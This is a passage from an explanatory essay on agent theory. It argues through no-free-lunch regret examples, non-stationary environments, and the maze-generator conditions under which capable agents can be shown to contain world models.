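Suppose a courier has to choose between two bridges each morning for ten days. Exactly one bridge is open each day, and the courier learns which one that evening. A world is a list of which bridge is open on each of the ten days, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds, and the class contains all of them.

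1. On any morning, whatever has happened so far, the left bridge is open in half of the worlds that fit the courier's record and the right bridge in the other half.
2. Averaged over all the worlds, every policy is therefore right on five days out of ten, even if it uses memory and elaborate forecasts.
3. So for every policy there is at least one world in which it is right on five days or fewer. The best policy for that world is right on all ten, so the courier's regret there is at least five.
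4. A courier who tosses a coin has an expected regret of exactly five in every world.

This is a *no-free-lunch* argument. No courier qualifies under a regret limit of four, and a limit of five admits even the courier with the coin, who knows nothing. So no limit admits only couriers with a model. Similarly, the class of all small continuous perturbations was too wide for any smooth controller of finite size to handle.

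The real world is more regular than this, so a useful class has to exclude most of these worlds or give them little weight. Hughes and colleagues' learnability requirement similarly excludes the television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary channels. But it does not specify which regularities the remaining worlds share, and a theorem about models requires that specification.

### When the environment keeps changing

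The recovery theorem requires fixed transition probabilities and an agent that can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* relaxes other assumptions but keeps these two.

Suppose a robot's gripper wears out, so its chance of gripping a jar falls steadily from 0.9 on the first attempt to 0.5 on the tenth. The expected number of successes is seven, the same as with a constant chance of 0.7, and a perfect agent would switch buttons at the same threshold in both cases. An observer would infer a probability of 0.7 even though the chance is only 0.5 by the last attempt.

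One could treat the amount of wear as part of the environment's state. The transition probabilities would then be constant, but a worn gripper never becomes new again, so the agent could not return to earlier states. Irreversible changes can also make the performance requirement trivial to meet. If a bridge collapses for good, the best possible chance of reaching the far bank is zero, which every agent achieves.

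Offering the agent a series of lotteries avoids some of these difficulties. *What Capable Agents Must Know* says that its version of this method works for any history and any test, without assumptions about how the environment evolves, and suggests using it on advanced agents in open-ended settings. But each series reveals only one probability at one moment. With ten lotteries per test, 1,000 predictions would take 10,000 lotteries, and the agent would still need low average regret on them. Recovering a general rule for updating the predictions requires stronger assumptions, which according to the paper are likely to hold mainly in restricted settings that can be reset.

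### What novelty leaves untested

*What Capable Agents Must Know* also states a more basic limit, that no theorem can prove an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. A generator might produce new mazes forever without including a locked door, and an agent could do perfectly in all of them without learning what keys are for.

The paper's theorems require a minimum share of tests with clearly likely outcomes and a minimum share with clearly unlikely ones. Otherwise, an agent that always bets "yes" could do well on an unlimited supply of new questions if the answer was nearly always yes. Nobody can check whether future questions meet this requirement unless someone has specified them.

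Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability do not guarantee coverage. One of their main examples of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing against itself and kept finding strategies new to human experts. But programs trained in a similar way lose to attacks simple enough for amateurs to learn.

Some domains may also be impossible to learn. If no agent can learn an accurate model of a domain, none can have low regret on long sequences of goals there. *General agents contain world models* therefore concludes that agents with bounded regret are effectively limited to "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn the dynamics and plan with them. In other domains, an agent would have to learn as it goes, no faster than it can interact with the world. An environment can therefore be too open-ended for any agent to satisfy the condition.

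### Making the condition usable

The condition needs a generator with a known set of parameters, but such a generator can still produce too many environments to memorise. For example, if each cell of a 10 by 10 grid can be open or blocked, the class of layouts is precisely defined but has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) members, so no agent could store a route for each one.

It also needs a stated set of goals and a regret bound that some agent can meet across all the generator's environments. For an agent without a map, that may mean measuring regret only after a period of exploration, or comparing the agent with the best policy that also has to explore.

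Finally, the environments must share something fixed for the agent to model. For instance, the robot's wheels might slip in every maze, so the forward command works 90 per cent of the time. Each maze meets the assumptions of the recovery theorem if the robot sees the whole layout and can get from any open cell to any other. If the robot also had a low failure rate on deep either-or goals about slipping, the 90 per cent figure could be recovered from its policy, and it would be the same in every maze. This form of the condition combines domain shift across mazes with many goals within each maze.

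Even then, the class must be one on which strategies without a model fail. In a maze with narrow corridors whose walls all connect to the outer wall, an agent that keeps its right hand on the wall eventually visits every cell, so it would find the goal in any such maze without a map or memory of where it had been. It could fail if the maze had free-standing walls, because it might circle one forever. It could also fail if it had limited time to reach a second goal in the same maze, because it would explore the same dead ends again.

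Such a condition may require only a narrow model, like the partial world models of Khetarpal and colleagues. If none of the goals in the mazes depended on slipping, the robot's policy might not show how often it slips.

A generator like Genie 4 is harder to use in this way. Its simulated physics comes from a trained network, not from equations, so there is no list of the rules that hold in all its worlds. Researchers would have to identify any such rules by experiment before they could say what a successful agent should have modelled.
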